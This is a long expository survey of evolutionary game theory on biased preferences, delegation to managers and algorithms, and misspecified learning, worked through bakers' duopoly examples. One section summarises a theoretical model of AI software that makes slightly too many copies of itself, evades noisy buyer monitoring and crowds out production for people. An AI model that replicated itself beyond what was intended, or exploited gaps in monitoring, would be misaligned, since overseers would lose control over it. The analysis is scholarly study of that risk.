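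If types are visible ($p = 1$), a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that it gives the highest payoff two players can get by using the same strategy. Otherwise, some newcomer could earn as much as the residents when playing them and more when playing its own kind. But an efficient outcome may not be stable. Bakers who are indifferent to everything might bring the efficient 33.3 loaves each. If they also brought 33.3 against a realist, the realist would bring 41.7 and earn more than they do. An efficient outcome is always stable if it is also a strict Nash equilibrium of the actual game.

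If types are hidden ($p = 0$), residents cannot recognize a newcomer who plays a better reply and respond differently to them. A stable outcome must therefore be a Nash equilibrium of the actual game, as in Ely and Yilankaya's earlier model. Every strict Nash equilibrium is stable. In the bakers' game, the stable outcome is 40 loaves each.

Between these extremes, Dekel and colleagues find that the results for pure strategies still hold when visibility is almost perfect or almost absent, except that any visibility at all may be enough to destabilize an inefficient strict equilibrium, as in the example of the old and new technologies. The same kind of entrant can invade a population of realists who bring 40 loaves. Let entrants also bring 40 loaves, unless they recognize one of their own kind, in which case they bring 30. When only one of two entrants recognizes the other, she loses 100 by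 bringing fewer loaves, but her partner gains 200. Each entrant is equally likely to be in either position, so entrants gain on average. If each independently recognizes the other in one encounter out of 100, then when two entrants meet, each averages about 1 more than a realist would.

But 33.3 loaves each isn't safe at that level of visibility either. A newcomer who brings 41.7 goes unrecognized 99% of the time. Even if the residents who recognized her cut her earnings to zero, she would average about 1,719, compared with their 1,667.

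### What remains of the case for a particular bias

The value $\tau^* = 5.26$ is thus stable against other degrees of optimism but not against every other kind of preference. A researcher who predicts a specific bias has to explain why the competing preferences would differ only in the degree of that bias. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, argue that models should allow all preferences unless there is a good reason, such as a biological constraint, to exclude some.

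The broader claim that visible realists do not last still holds, because realists earn 1,600 each, less than the efficient 1,667, and so fail the wider test too. But this test only assesses stability, so knowing that matchers could displace optimists doesn't tell us what a population with every conceivable preference would become. Heifetz and colleagues track how the whole mixture of preferences changes over time, which they consider necessary for making predictions.

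An entrant can perform a secret handshake with a simple preference. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, agents differ only in the weight $\delta$, between 0 and 1, that they put on the other's payoff, with weight $1-\delta$ on their own. In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 4.5 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent with $\delta = 0.15$ values mutual cooperation at 4.5 and defecting against a cooperator at only 4.25, so it is willing to cooperate with its own kind. Against a selfish agent, who always defects, it values defecting at 1 and cooperating at 0.75, so it defects too.

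These conditional cooperators earn as much as selfish agents when the two types meet, and can earn more when they meet each other. Agents cooperate conditionally only if their altruism is moderate, here between 0.1 and 0.2. Agents above that range cooperate even with defectors. Conditional cooperation also requires the gain from cheating a cooperator to be smaller than the loss from cooperating with a defector.

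### Preferences that depend on who the opponent is

The matchers could displace the optimists because the optimists cared only about quantities and prices. An optimist who recognized a matcher had no wish to treat her differently from other opponents. Herold and Kuzmics allow preferences to depend directly on the opponent's type and otherwise keep Dekel and colleagues' model almost unchanged.

Suppose residents bring 42.1 loaves when they meet one another, as the optimists do, but want to ruin anyone of a different type and bring 80 loaves against her. Her best response is to bring 30, which earns her 900. Even if newcomers earn 1,667 from one another, they average only about 908 when they are 1% of the population. Residents earn only 400 in their few encounters with newcomers but still average about 1,540, so the inefficient population is now stable.

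Herold and Kuzmics prove that preferences of this kind can sustain any symmetric outcome that gives players more than their minmax payoff, which is the most a player can get when the opponent tries to minimize that player's payoff. The result holds when visibility is perfect or almost perfect. The theory then predicts that agents will discriminate between types, but it barely restricts how they will behave among themselves.

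Such preferences are plausible. Herold and Kuzmics cite an experiment by Gary Charness and David Levine in which workers received a wage that combined an amount chosen by the firm with a random amount. Workers reacted differently to the same total depending on whether the firm had been generous or they had been lucky. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) includes a hierarchy of such types in a model of trade. Some agents refuse to trade with partners who are not altruistic, others refuse partners who do not enforce altruism, and so on. Agents at the top compare all of a partner's traits with their own.

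Stability does not explain how discrimination begins. A single discriminator among realists brings 80 loaves to every encounter and earns 400, while the realists earn 1,600 from one another. She would earn more than the realists only if there were many other discriminators around her.

A modeller can also exclude such types on purpose. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) assumes that agents think the same facts apply whichever group they face. If agents could believe that the facts changed with the opponent, it would follow trivially that they favour their own group and that many errors succeed.

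### Hidden types and partly moral preferences

When types are hidden, residents can't recognize newcomers and treat them differently. Alger and Weibull show that selection then favors one preference, the partly moral one described earlier, with the weight $\kappa$ equal to the index of assortativity, $\sigma$. This holds even if almost any preference may appear, including altruism, spite and a commitment to one particular action.

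Bakers with this preference maximize what a rare entrant would earn on average. When they are the residents, they therefore already bring the quantity that would be best for an entrant, so no entrant can earn more than they do. In this market it is

$$x = \frac{a}{2 + b + \sigma b}.$$

Let $\sigma = 1/2$, as for siblings. Realists earn 1,600. An entrant among them who is committed to 36 loaves earns 1,584 from realists and 1,656 from her own kind, so she averages 1,620, more than the realists. Moral bakers bring 36.4 loaves and earn 1,653. Entrants among them who bring 40 loaves earn 1,673 from moral bakers but only 1,600 from one another, so they average 1,636, less than the moral bakers.

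Alger and Weibull's theorem shows that partly moral types with $\kappa = \sigma$ are stable against all types that behave differently, provided they have a unique best reply to what they do among themselves. It also shows that any type that settles on a single action different from theirs is unstable, provided that for every possible action there is a type committed to it. Without these committed types, a vulnerable population might never face an entrant that could outperform it.

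Selection favours the moral bakers' quantity, though, and other motives can lead to that quantity. An altruist who gives her rival's income a weight of $1/2$ also brings 36.4 loaves in this population. So does a selfish pessimist with $\tau = -9.1$, who is wrong about demand. All three earn the same, so selection favours none of them over the others. Alger and Weibull therefore exclude types that behave the same way from their claim of stability.

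These types can behave differently when circumstances change. If demand doubles to $a = 200$, the moral and altruistic bakers bring 72.7 loaves among their own kind, while the pessimists bring 76.4. Moral and altruistic bakers also react differently to an unusual opponent. A fully moral baker brings 33.3 loaves whatever her rival does, but a fully altruistic one brings only 30 if he brings 40, because she cares that her loaves lower the price of his.

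Selfishness can also survive some assortment. In a prisoner's dilemma from Alger and Weibull, two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 3 each, while a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator gets 2. A partly moral agent defects in this game if its degree of morality $\kappa$ is below one quarter. Selfish agents also defect, so they are not unstable when assortment $\sigma$ is below one quarter.

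The model takes $\sigma$ as given, but people often choose whom they deal with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect approach is incomplete unless it also explains how preferences and matching shape each other.

### Agents that follow fixed habits

Standard models of altruism and spite assume that every agent works out a best reply to its opponent. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022), in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, add agents who always take the same action. Other agents know what that action is and respond to it.

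In the bakers' game, spiteful residents with $s = -0.2$ bring 41.7 loaves each. An entrant who always brings 41.7 earns the same as they do, so selection no longer removes her. A population that always brings 40 loaves is also secure, because an optimistic or spiteful entrant cannot make its members bring fewer. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove for a general class of symmetric games that both kinds of population are neutrally stable, meaning that entrants can earn as much as the residents but not more. Neither kind is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, so altruism and spite are no longer uniquely stable.

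Working out a best reply may also take more effort than following a habit. If that effort lowers fitness even slightly, the habit of playing the actual game's Nash equilibrium becomes the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Members of the population then behave as realists would, but they do so out of habit, without maximizing anything.

The same penalty for complexity can keep out the secret handshake. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that treating strangers and one's own kind differently is more complex than always doing the same thing. If the handshake lowers entrants' payoff by 1 per encounter in a population that always brings 40 loaves, and they gain 67 when they meet one another, they do worse than the residents while they make up less than about 1.5% of the population. So a small penalty stops a lone mutant but might not stop a modest group that arrived together.

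Fixed habits require more rules when agents face several games. Suppose the bakers sell in two towns, with $b = 0.5$ in the first and $b = -0.5$ in the second. A baker with fixed habits needs one rule for the first town (bake 40 loaves) and another for the second (bake 66.7). A baker who maximizes $\pi_i + s\pi_j$ can use the same value of $s$ in both. If she spends equal time in each town, selection on $s$ alone settles at about 0.15, which is mild altruism. The stable value would be −0.2 in the first town alone and 0.33 in the second alone. The combined value is closer to the second town's because sales and earnings are larger there.

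DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations that play two games of this form. In each round, most agents switched to the best reply to a randomly chosen member of the population, and a few switched to a random strategy. Populations converged to altruistic or spiteful preferences when the penalty for each additional rule was large enough. When the two kinds of game were equally common, a bias towards altruism evolved, as in the two towns. Even a small share of games with strong negative effects on the other player could make the whole population spiteful. If the two games were very similar, however, agents did best with one fixed action for both.

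These simulations show that preferences can become stable again, but not that they usually do. In most of the simulations, DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty to roughly the lowest level at which preferences almost always won. They acknowledge that this level may look unrealistically high relative to the effort of working out best replies, but respond that an agent may need to develop a general method only once, while it has to keep learning new habits and recognizing when each applies. They also suggest that, if the training tasks satisfy the model's assumptions, reinforcement-learning agents trained together might acquire altruistic or spiteful preferences for similar reasons, since training often penalizes complexity.

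## Choosing a biased delegate on purpose: managers, algorithms and AI agents

A baker cannot choose her own type, but an owner who hires a manager can choose the manager's goal. If the manager's pay depends on the shop's profit plus a bonus of $\tau_i$ for each loaf, he maximizes $\pi_i + \tau_i x_i$, just as an optimist does. The owner cares about actual profit, which takes the place of fitness. Economists call this strategic delegation.

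### Managers with a sales bonus

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies competing owners who write incentive contracts for their managers. When firms compete in quantities, each manager's reward for producing another unit exceeds the profit that the unit brings the firm.

In the bakers' market with $a = 100$ and $b = 0.5$, the best bonus per loaf equals the best degree of optimism. Against a profit-maximizing manager, the best bonus is 5.36, and it leaves the owner 7 better off. If both owners pay a bonus, the best bonus is 5.26, and each owner ends up worse off than if neither paid one.

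Rewarding sales revenue has the same effect when baking costs money. Suppose the price starts at 120 and each loaf costs 20 to bake, which leaves the same 100 as before. A manager whose pay is weighted 73.7% on profit and 26.3% on revenue ignores 26.3% of the baking cost, or 5.26 per loaf.

When firms compete in prices, Fershtman and Judd find the opposite distortion. Each owner wants her manager to charge more, so she makes a sale worth less to him than to the firm. With $b = -0.5$, managers act as if each loaf cost 9.09 more than it does, and both firms earn more, as two optimistic shops did. The distortions are smaller if costs are uncertain when contracts are signed, and larger if the firms' costs are correlated.

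Heifetz and colleagues proved that in almost every smooth game, a player can gain by appointing some delegate whose goals differ from her own, but their theorem leaves out the delegate's wages. An owner who could run the shop herself gains only 7 by appointing the ideal manager, so hiring him loses her money if he costs more than that. If she needs a manager anyway, she still has to lower his fixed salary to offset his bonus, which comes to 230 (5.36 on each of 42.9 loaves).

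Michael Katz raised a more basic objection in 1991, which is that rivals often cannot see the contract. Suppose both owners announce bonuses of 5.26 and everyone believes them, so each shop is expected to bring 42.1 loaves. If one owner secretly cancels her manager's bonus, he will bring 39.5 loaves and she will earn 1,558 instead of 1,551. Her rival has the same incentive, so neither should believe the other's announcement, and both shops end up bringing 40 loaves. As with hidden types, the objection is weaker if the same managers meet every day and can react to each other's quantities, provided that the owners don't change the contracts.

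### Foresight and blind selection

An owner who understands the market can choose the best contract directly, while selection can favour only types that already exist. In the earlier population of realists and type-20 optimists, realists took over because there were no moderate optimists. An owner in that market could write a moderate bonus into the contract.

The owners cannot escape their prisoner's dilemma through foresight alone, but they can with a richer contract. In 1991, Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai showed that publicly observable contracts can support cooperative outcomes that the players could not reach on their own. For example, if each owner pays its manager to match the rival's output, the managers can settle on the efficient quantity.

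However, a sincere error can be a more reliable commitment than a contract, because an owner who foresees the contract's effect may later want to undo it. An optimist bakes too many loaves because she thinks they will pay, so she has no wish to stop. An owner knows that the extra loaves pay only because of how her rival reacts, so once he has reacted she would like to cancel the bonus.

Dufwenberg and Güth compared selection and delegation in a 1999 article on a market with two sellers. When they set up the models in ways that seemed comparable, selection made the sellers more competitive than in the usual equilibrium, but delegation did not change the outcome. Whether choosing a bias has the same effect as inheriting one thus depends on the details of the contract.

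### Do owners choose the contracts that theory predicts?

*Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004) tested the theory in the laboratory. Participants playing owners in a quantity-setting duopoly chose between two contracts for their managers. One rewarded profit alone, and the other added a sales bonus. Theory predicts that owners will choose the bonus, but the participants rarely did.

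The working paper *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) explains that the owners were right to avoid the bonus, because managers with different contracts did not play the predicted equilibrium against each other. In the bakers' market, such a departure can turn the owner's gain into a loss. A manager with a bonus of 5.36 should bring 42.9 loaves and his rival should cut back to 39.3, which would earn the manager's owner 7 more than without the bonus. If the rival keeps bringing 40, the manager brings 42.7 and his owner earns about 1,593, which is 7 less than without the bonus.

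Secrecy cannot explain this result. Potters and Yang (2019) note in *Delegation with complements and substitutes* that an experiment lets participants observe contracts without noise, which is the most favourable condition for the theory. They report a more supportive experiment by Iván Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues (2016), in which owners made their managers more aggressive by paying them less when the competitor's profits were higher. Such a contract gives the manager the same aims as a spiteful baker. The results of the two experiments conflict on whether owners use delegation strategically, and the first suggests that this depends on whether owners can count on the other side to back down.

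### Firms that profit from naive data analysis

A firm can also delegate to an algorithm that estimates how customers respond to its prices or advertisements. *Naive analytics* (Berman and Heller, 2025) studies an equilibrium in which each firm does what is best according to its algorithm's estimates, and the algorithms' biases are best replies to one another. The firms overestimate how well advertising works and spend too much on it. When they compete in prices, they also underestimate price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%, so they charge too much.

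A calculation shows why such an error can be profitable. Let each of two shops sell $q_i = 100 - p_i + 0.5p_j$ loaves, where $p_i$ is its own price and $p_j$ its rival's. If a shop raises its price by 1 and its rival's price stays the same, it sells one loaf fewer. Suppose that its algorithm estimates the loss at $\alpha$ loaves instead. The shop then chooses the price at which $q_i = \alpha p_i$, because there the estimated revenue gained by charging more per loaf equals the estimated revenue lost by selling fewer loaves.

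But its rival does not stand still. A rival with the same algorithm raises its own price by $0.5/(1+\alpha)$, which sends some customers back. Once the rival has reacted, the shop has lost only

$$1 - \frac{0.25}{1+\alpha}$$

loaves. The most profitable estimate is the one that equals this smaller loss, which gives $\alpha^2 = 0.75$, or $\alpha \approx 0.87$. The algorithm is wrong about what would happen if the rival's price stayed the same, but right about what happens after the rival has moved.

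With accurate algorithms, the shops charge 66.7 and earn 4,444 each. With these biased ones, they charge 73.2 and earn 4,641.

The bias can survive for two reasons. First, it doesn't show up in the shop's ordinary sales figures. Every day an optimistic baker sees a lower price than she expected, whereas this shop correctly predicts that it will sell 63.4 loaves at its usual price. Its predictions are wrong only for prices it isn't charging. Second, correcting the error eventually lowers profit. If one shop switches to an accurate algorithm, it cuts its price to 68.3 and its earnings rise to 4,665. Its rival then cuts its price too, and after both have adjusted, the first shop earns only 4,617. The accurate algorithm would therefore look better in a short trial, even though the biased one would earn more in a longer trial.

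Both shops gain here because prices are strategic complements. Berman and Heller find that biased analysis leaves all firms better off than in the ordinary Nash equilibrium in games with complements, and worse off in games with substitutes. If the bakers instead compete in quantities with $b = 0.5$, by the same calculation each underestimates by 13% how much an extra loaf lowers its price. Each brings 42.3 loaves and earns 1,547 rather than 1,600.

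### An AI that cannot defect

People may soon let AI agents bargain and trade for them, and could choose an agent because of what it refuses to do. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Wallice Ao and Jiabin Wu use a theoretical model, with no data on actual AI users, to study what happens to human preferences when people have this choice. In the model, people choose their AI with foresight, while blind selection acts on the people.

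Pairs of strangers play a prisoner's dilemma through their AI agents. In the numerical illustration, mutual cooperation gives each person 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at 3 more than its payoff and so prefer cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting one. Nobody can see another person's type. Without AI, conditional cooperators can cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population, and below that share everyone defects.

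Each person chooses between a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained one. Players see each other's AI before they act. Selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and always defect. When conditional cooperators make up less than half of the population, those with an unconstrained AI cooperate with a moral AI and defect against an unconstrained one.

A conditional cooperator who adopts the moral AI gains 5, in her own valuation, whenever she meets another conditional cooperator who has not adopted it, because the two now cooperate instead of defecting. She loses 1 whenever she meets a selfish person. If $x$ is the share of conditional cooperators and none of them has the moral AI yet, adopting it is worthwhile if $5x > 1 - x$, which means $x > 1/6$.

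Suppose that $x = 0.4$. In equilibrium, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI. Adoption stops there because too few people remain whose behaviour it would change. The average material payoffs are:

| Person | Material payoff |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with a moral AI | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI | 1.56 |
| Selfish person | 2.12 |

Everyone earns more than the 1 they would get without the moral AI. But selfish people earn the most, because they exploit every moral AI they meet, so selection increases their share. As conditional cooperators become rarer, fewer of them adopt the moral AI. The share of conditional cooperators falls towards one sixth and adoption falls towards zero, until nearly everyone defects again. Without the moral AI, both types would have kept earning 1, and the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at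 0.4.

This decline happens because users of a moral AI must play with whomever they meet, whereas the first mover in the trust game could turn away partners without a conscience. Mimicry plays no part, since a selfish person can display a moral AI only by accepting its constraint.

Ao and Wu then relax three assumptions:

- **Imperfect visibility:** If each player sees the other's AI only half of the time, the moral AI attracts fewer users, and adoption ends when the share of conditional cooperators falls to one third. In most of the earlier models, hiding types removed the advantage of unselfish preferences. Here, hiding the AI protects them, because fewer people expose themselves to exploitation. The result holds in this example if players see each other's AI more than a third of the time.
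- **Leaky constraints:** Suppose that the constraint fails in one encounter out of five and leaves the user free to defect, but her opponent cannot tell when this happens. Conditional cooperators still respond to the moral AI by cooperating, so the leak makes it more attractive to users. They keep adopting it until their share falls to one seventh, which is lower than with a perfect constraint.
- **Refusal to interact:** If people can decline a match after seeing the other's AI, there is an equilibrium in which both types use moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't. Everyone earns 3 and selection stops. But other equilibria still favour selfish people. If declining gives each side 0.5, such equilibria exist even when conditional cooperators are only a tenth of the population, too few for anyone to adopt moral AI in the original model.

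Current infrastructure for AI agents provides only part of the visibility that the model needs. Ao and Wu cite the Agent2Agent protocol, which requires an agent to publish a card with details such as its provider, version and capabilities. The card does not certify how the agent will behave.

The decline also depends on the moral AI cooperating with everyone. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that players can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once by submitting programs that read each other's code. A program that cooperated only with copies of itself would earn 3 against another copy and 1 against a defector, so selfish people could not exploit its users. Selfish people could use the program too, but they would then have to cooperate with its other users.

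### AI that copies itself

In Ao and Wu's model, an AI spreads only if people adopt it. *The Selfish Machine* argues that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AI, because people with foresight can select for traits such as docility. But it accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents a theoretical model that lies between these cases. Firms buy machines and decide how much electricity to give them, but the software in each machine divides the machine's output between new machines and goods for people. Every new machine carries a copy of the same software. The software's type is $h$, the number of copies it makes before it produces anything else.

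Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, each machine lasts one round, and a machine with $e$ units of electricity produces $4e/(1+e)$ units of output. The efficient economy has 100 machines of type $h = 1$. Each uses one unit of electricity to produce two units of output. One of these replaces the machine, and the other goes to consumers.

A copying error now creates a machine of type 1.1. If buyers can't tell it from the others, it gets the same electricity and makes 1.1 copies of itself, so its descendants nearly double in seven generations. Ely and Szentes prove that when software is completely opaque, machines produce only machines in the only stable equilibrium. In the example, 300 machines would each get a third of a unit of electricity and produce only their own replacement, leaving nothing for people.

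If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can stop self-promoting machines from spreading. Suppose that machines of type 1.1 sell for nothing. A firm that owns one could produce at most 0.9 units of consumer goods from a unit of electricity that costs 1, so it leaves the machine switched off. But transparency doesn't guarantee this outcome, because there is also an equilibrium where all machines sell for the same price and the self-promoting ones still spread.

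In the cases in between, buyers see how many copies a machine made, plus a random error. Ely and Szentes prove that even if the error is tiny, the efficient economy is unstable and only the economy without consumer goods is stable. A machine that makes slightly too many copies gains in proportion to the excess, but as the excess shrinks, the chance of detection falls much faster than the gain.

Suppose that the error is never larger than 0.1 and that its probability falls steadily to zero at that limit. A machine that makes 1.01 copies then gives a reading higher than an efficient machine could give only 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers scrap all its copies whenever that happens, its line grows by about 0.5% per generation.

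The theorem does not measure how quickly the efficient economy would break down. If the largest possible error is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the most successful deviant grows by only about 0.005% per generation, so it takes roughly 14,000 generations to double. Better monitoring may therefore greatly delay the breakdown without preventing it.

The result also depends on extreme errors being rare. If all errors up to 0.1 are equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies is identifiable 5% of the time. If buyers then scrap its offspring, its line shrinks by about 4% per generation. Ely and Szentes rule out this case by assuming that the error's probability density has no jumps.

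They also assume that people cannot modify the software. If buyers could overwrite the software on every new machine with a verified copy of the efficient program, a copying error would last only one generation and could not spread.

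## When agents learn from data but their model is wrong

The optimistic baker keeps her advantage only because her belief never changes, even though she always earns less than she expects. But errors can also survive in agents who learn, if the truth is not among the hypotheses they consider.

Economists call a set of hypotheses that excludes the truth a misspecified model. If a woman is certain that income tax is a flat percentage of income, she will never discover that the rate rises with income, however carefully she estimates that percentage from her tax bills.

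### The best hypothesis a wrong model allows

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, work out where this kind of learning leads. Each hypothesis $\theta$ assigns a probability $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every outcome $y$ of every action $x$, while the true probability is $Q(y \mid x)$. They measure how badly a hypothesis fits by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth,

$$K(\theta) = \sum_x w(x)\, E\!\left[\ln \frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(y \mid x)}\right],$$

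where $w(x)$ is how often the agent takes action $x$ and $E$ is the average over the outcomes that really occur. $K$ is zero if the hypothesis correctly predicts the results of everything the agent does. If outcomes vary normally around their average by a known amount, the hypothesis with the lowest $K$ is the one with the smallest squared prediction errors.

After $t$ observations, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 over hypothesis 2 by roughly $e^{t(K_2 - K_1)}$. If $K_2 - K_1 = 0.1$, then 100 observations multiply the odds by about 22,000. A Bayesian thus becomes certain of the best-fitting hypothesis in her model, even if that hypothesis is false.

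In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given her belief, which assigns positive probability only to the hypotheses with the lowest $K$. Nash equilibrium also requires optimal actions, but it requires beliefs to be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of such learners converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

The weights $w(x)$ depend on the agent's own actions, so her behaviour affects what she learns. In one of their examples, an instructor praises or criticizes a student's first performance and then sees a second. The two performances are independent, so a poor first performance tends to be followed by a better one whatever she says. She doesn't allow for this and concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. She therefore criticizes some good performances too, although misleading students lowers her payoff. If it lowers her payoff by twice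 the distance between the performance and the average, she ends up criticizing 81% of students instead of 50%. Her data keep supporting her belief, because the students she praises do worse the next time.

### Models that compete for adherents

Nothing in this example explains why instructors with the wrong model would persist alongside instructors with the right one. Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober address this in *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability*. Their agents inherit a model, which can contain many hypotheses, and learn within it. Two groups with different models meet at random. Agents can tell which group an opponent belongs to and may treat the groups differently, but they use all their encounters to work out what game they are playing. If a share $p$ of the population has the agent's own model, she adopts the hypothesis that minimizes

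$$p\,K_{\text{own}}(\theta) + (1-p)\,K_{\text{other}}(\theta),$$

where the two terms measure the misfit in encounters with each group. She then plays a best reply given that hypothesis. Models spread according to the payoffs their adherents actually receive.

Two firms again sell the same good at a price of 12 minus the total quantity, but the price now also varies randomly from day to day. An entrant is certain that each unit lowers the price by $r$ instead of 1, and she uses market prices to estimate what the price would be if nothing were sold. He and Libgober show that she sells $12/(2r+1)$ units against a realist.

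| Slope she believes in, $r$ | Starting price she infers | Units she brings | Units her rival brings | What she earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15.75 | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 1 (correct) | 12 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

The entrant with $r = 0.5$ earns as much as if she could commit to a quantity before her rival chose his. Unlike the optimist, she also predicts the average price correctly, expecting $7.5 - 0.5 \times 9 = 3$. Her mistakes about the slope and the starting price cancel out at the quantities she observes, so more data of the same kind won't reveal either mistake.

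Like the pricing algorithms in Berman and Heller's model, she is right about what happens after her rival has reacted. He cuts back by half a unit for each unit she adds, so the price falls by only 0.5. *Naive analytics equilibrium* (2020), an earlier version of their paper, predicts overconfidence in teamwork by similar reasoning.

If everyone comes to believe in a slope of 0.5, the formulas for this market imply that each firm brings 4.8 units and earns 11.52. A realist who joins them earns only 10.24, so realists cannot return even though the population is poorer than before.

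The entrant's advantage requires her to rule out the true slope, which is 1. If she considered a range of slopes that included 1, there would be an equilibrium in which she learned the truth and earned the same as realists. He and Libgober note that a model is guaranteed to displace the correct one only if it excludes some possibility that the correct one allows. The advantage also disappears, as it does with fixed biases, if agents in a single game never know which group they are facing.

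### When a fixed belief is not enough

In this market, a fixed error could give the entrant everything that learning does. A woman who is simply certain that the price is 7.5 minus half the total quantity also brings 6 units to market against a realist. Learning can matter when agents face different games that call for different commitments.

In He and Libgober's example, two players each have three possible actions and try to win a prize worth 1. They play game A half the time and game B the other half, in stretches long enough for them to learn from their results. The table shows a player's chance of winning if she sticks to one action and her opponent plays his best reply to it.

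| Her action | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Realists play action 2 against each other in game A and action 3 in game B, so they win 35% of the time. An entrant with one fixed belief reacts to her opponent in the same way in both games. Suppose she answers action 3 with action 1. In game A, a realist's best reply to action 1 is action 3, so the pair can settle on these actions, and she then wins only 10% of the time. Even if she won 55% of the time in game B, the most that game allows, she would average only 32.5%. By similar reasoning, she can be held to 22% if she answers action 3 with action 2, and to 30% if she answers it with action 3. So no entrant with a fixed belief is certain to do better than the realists.

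Suppose an entrant believes that her chances depend only on her own action. She considers two hypotheses, one for each column of the table. If she believes the first column while playing game B, she chooses action 2 and wins 14% of the time rather than the 30% she expected. The 14% matches the second column, so she switches hypotheses and plays action 1, which wins half of the time. In game A, the same process leads her to action 2. She averages 40% across the two games, more than the realists.

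He and Libgober compare her error to the "illusion of control", people's tendency to overestimate their own influence on events. She wrongly thinks that her opponent doesn't matter, but she correctly predicts what will happen after he has replied. They prove that such a model can invade whenever there is at least one game in which realists earn less than the best commitment would bring. The proof assumes that there are finitely many games and actions, and that results reveal which game is being played. The games must also differ enough that no fixed belief does better than realism. If the slope of demand were 1 in one market and 1.001 in another, for instance, a fixed belief in a slope of 0.5 would still do better.

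The proof constructs the most successful entrant possible, whose model already contains the result of the ideal commitment in every game. The theory does not explain how anyone would come to have such a model. Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober acknowledge that their framework doesn't explain which errors appear in the first place.

Learning can also determine whether a more familiar bias helps or harms those who have it. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020), an earlier version of their paper, studies firms that receive private forecasts of demand. Some firms think their rivals' forecasts resemble their own more closely than they do. When such a firm gets a good forecast, it expects its rival to produce a lot, which gives it a reason to produce less. But the price then turns out higher than that much production should allow, so the firm infers that supply hardly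 lowers prices and produces more. The second effect is stronger. The bias therefore raises a firm's profits against realists if firms learn how supply affects prices, but lowers them if firms already know.

### Weak when rare, strong when common

What agents learn depends on whom they meet, so the success of a model can depend on how common it is. He and Libgober illustrate this with two partners who each invest 1 or 2 units. Suppose that each unit returns an amount equal to the partners' total investment, plus noise, and that the second unit costs 5.5. The average payoffs then form a prisoner's dilemma:

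| | Partner invests 1 | Partner invests 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **She invests 1** | 2 | 3 |
| **She invests 2** | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Realists invest 1. Entrants wrongly believe that each unit invested returns $b$ times the total investment, minus 6, and they estimate $b$ from experience. After a total investment of 3, they see a return of 3 and infer that $b = 3$. After a total of 4, they infer that $b = 2.5$. They think investing 2 with a partner who invests 1 is worthwhile if their estimate of $b$ is above 2.875.

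A lone entrant meets only realists. She invests 2, infers that $b = 3$ and therefore keeps investing 2, so she earns 0.5 while realists earn 2 from one another. Against another entrant she would earn 2.5, while a realist would earn 3.

In a population of entrants, however, partners invest 2 each and infer that $b = 2.5$. They still find it worthwhile to invest 2 with one another, but not with a partner who invests 1, so the same false model now makes them act like conditional cooperators. A realist who joins them can no longer exploit them and earns 2, while they earn 2.5.

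He and Libgober call this a stability reversal and prove that two fixed beliefs cannot produce it. In this example, if the noise is normally distributed, once entrants make up about 43% of the population, they stop investing 2 with realists altogether. The model explains how entrants could persist after reaching that share, but something other than selection for payoff would have to raise them to it.

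### Coarse reasoning in the centipede game

People may also misjudge opponents because they keep track only of average behaviour. Philippe Jehiel proposed in 2005 that players group similar situations together and expect an opponent to act the same way in all of them. He and Libgober let players who reason like this compete with realists in a longer centipede game than Gamba's. The following payoffs fit their model:

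| How the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at move 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second player stops at move 2 | −3 | 5 |
| First player stops at move 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Second player stops at move 4 | −1 | 7 |
| First player stops at move 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Second player stops at move 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 6 |

Two realists earn nothing. The second player would stop at move 6, so the first player would stop at move 5, and so on back to move 1.

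Coarse reasoners pass until move 6. The first mover's opponent passes twice and then stops, so she concludes that he stops a third of the time at each of his moves. At move 5, she therefore expects $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 6 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = 4.33$ from passing, which is more than the 4 she would get by stopping. But he always stops at move 6, so she gets 1.

Averaged over both roles, a coarse reasoner earns 2.5 against a realist and 5 against another coarse reasoner. A realist earns 6.5 against a coarse reasoner and 0 against another realist. Each type earns more than the other when it is rare, so the two coexist. Coarse reasoners make up 62.5% of the population in equilibrium, where both types average about 4.1. In He and Libgober's formula, the share of coarse reasoners rises with the length of the game and with the gains from passing.

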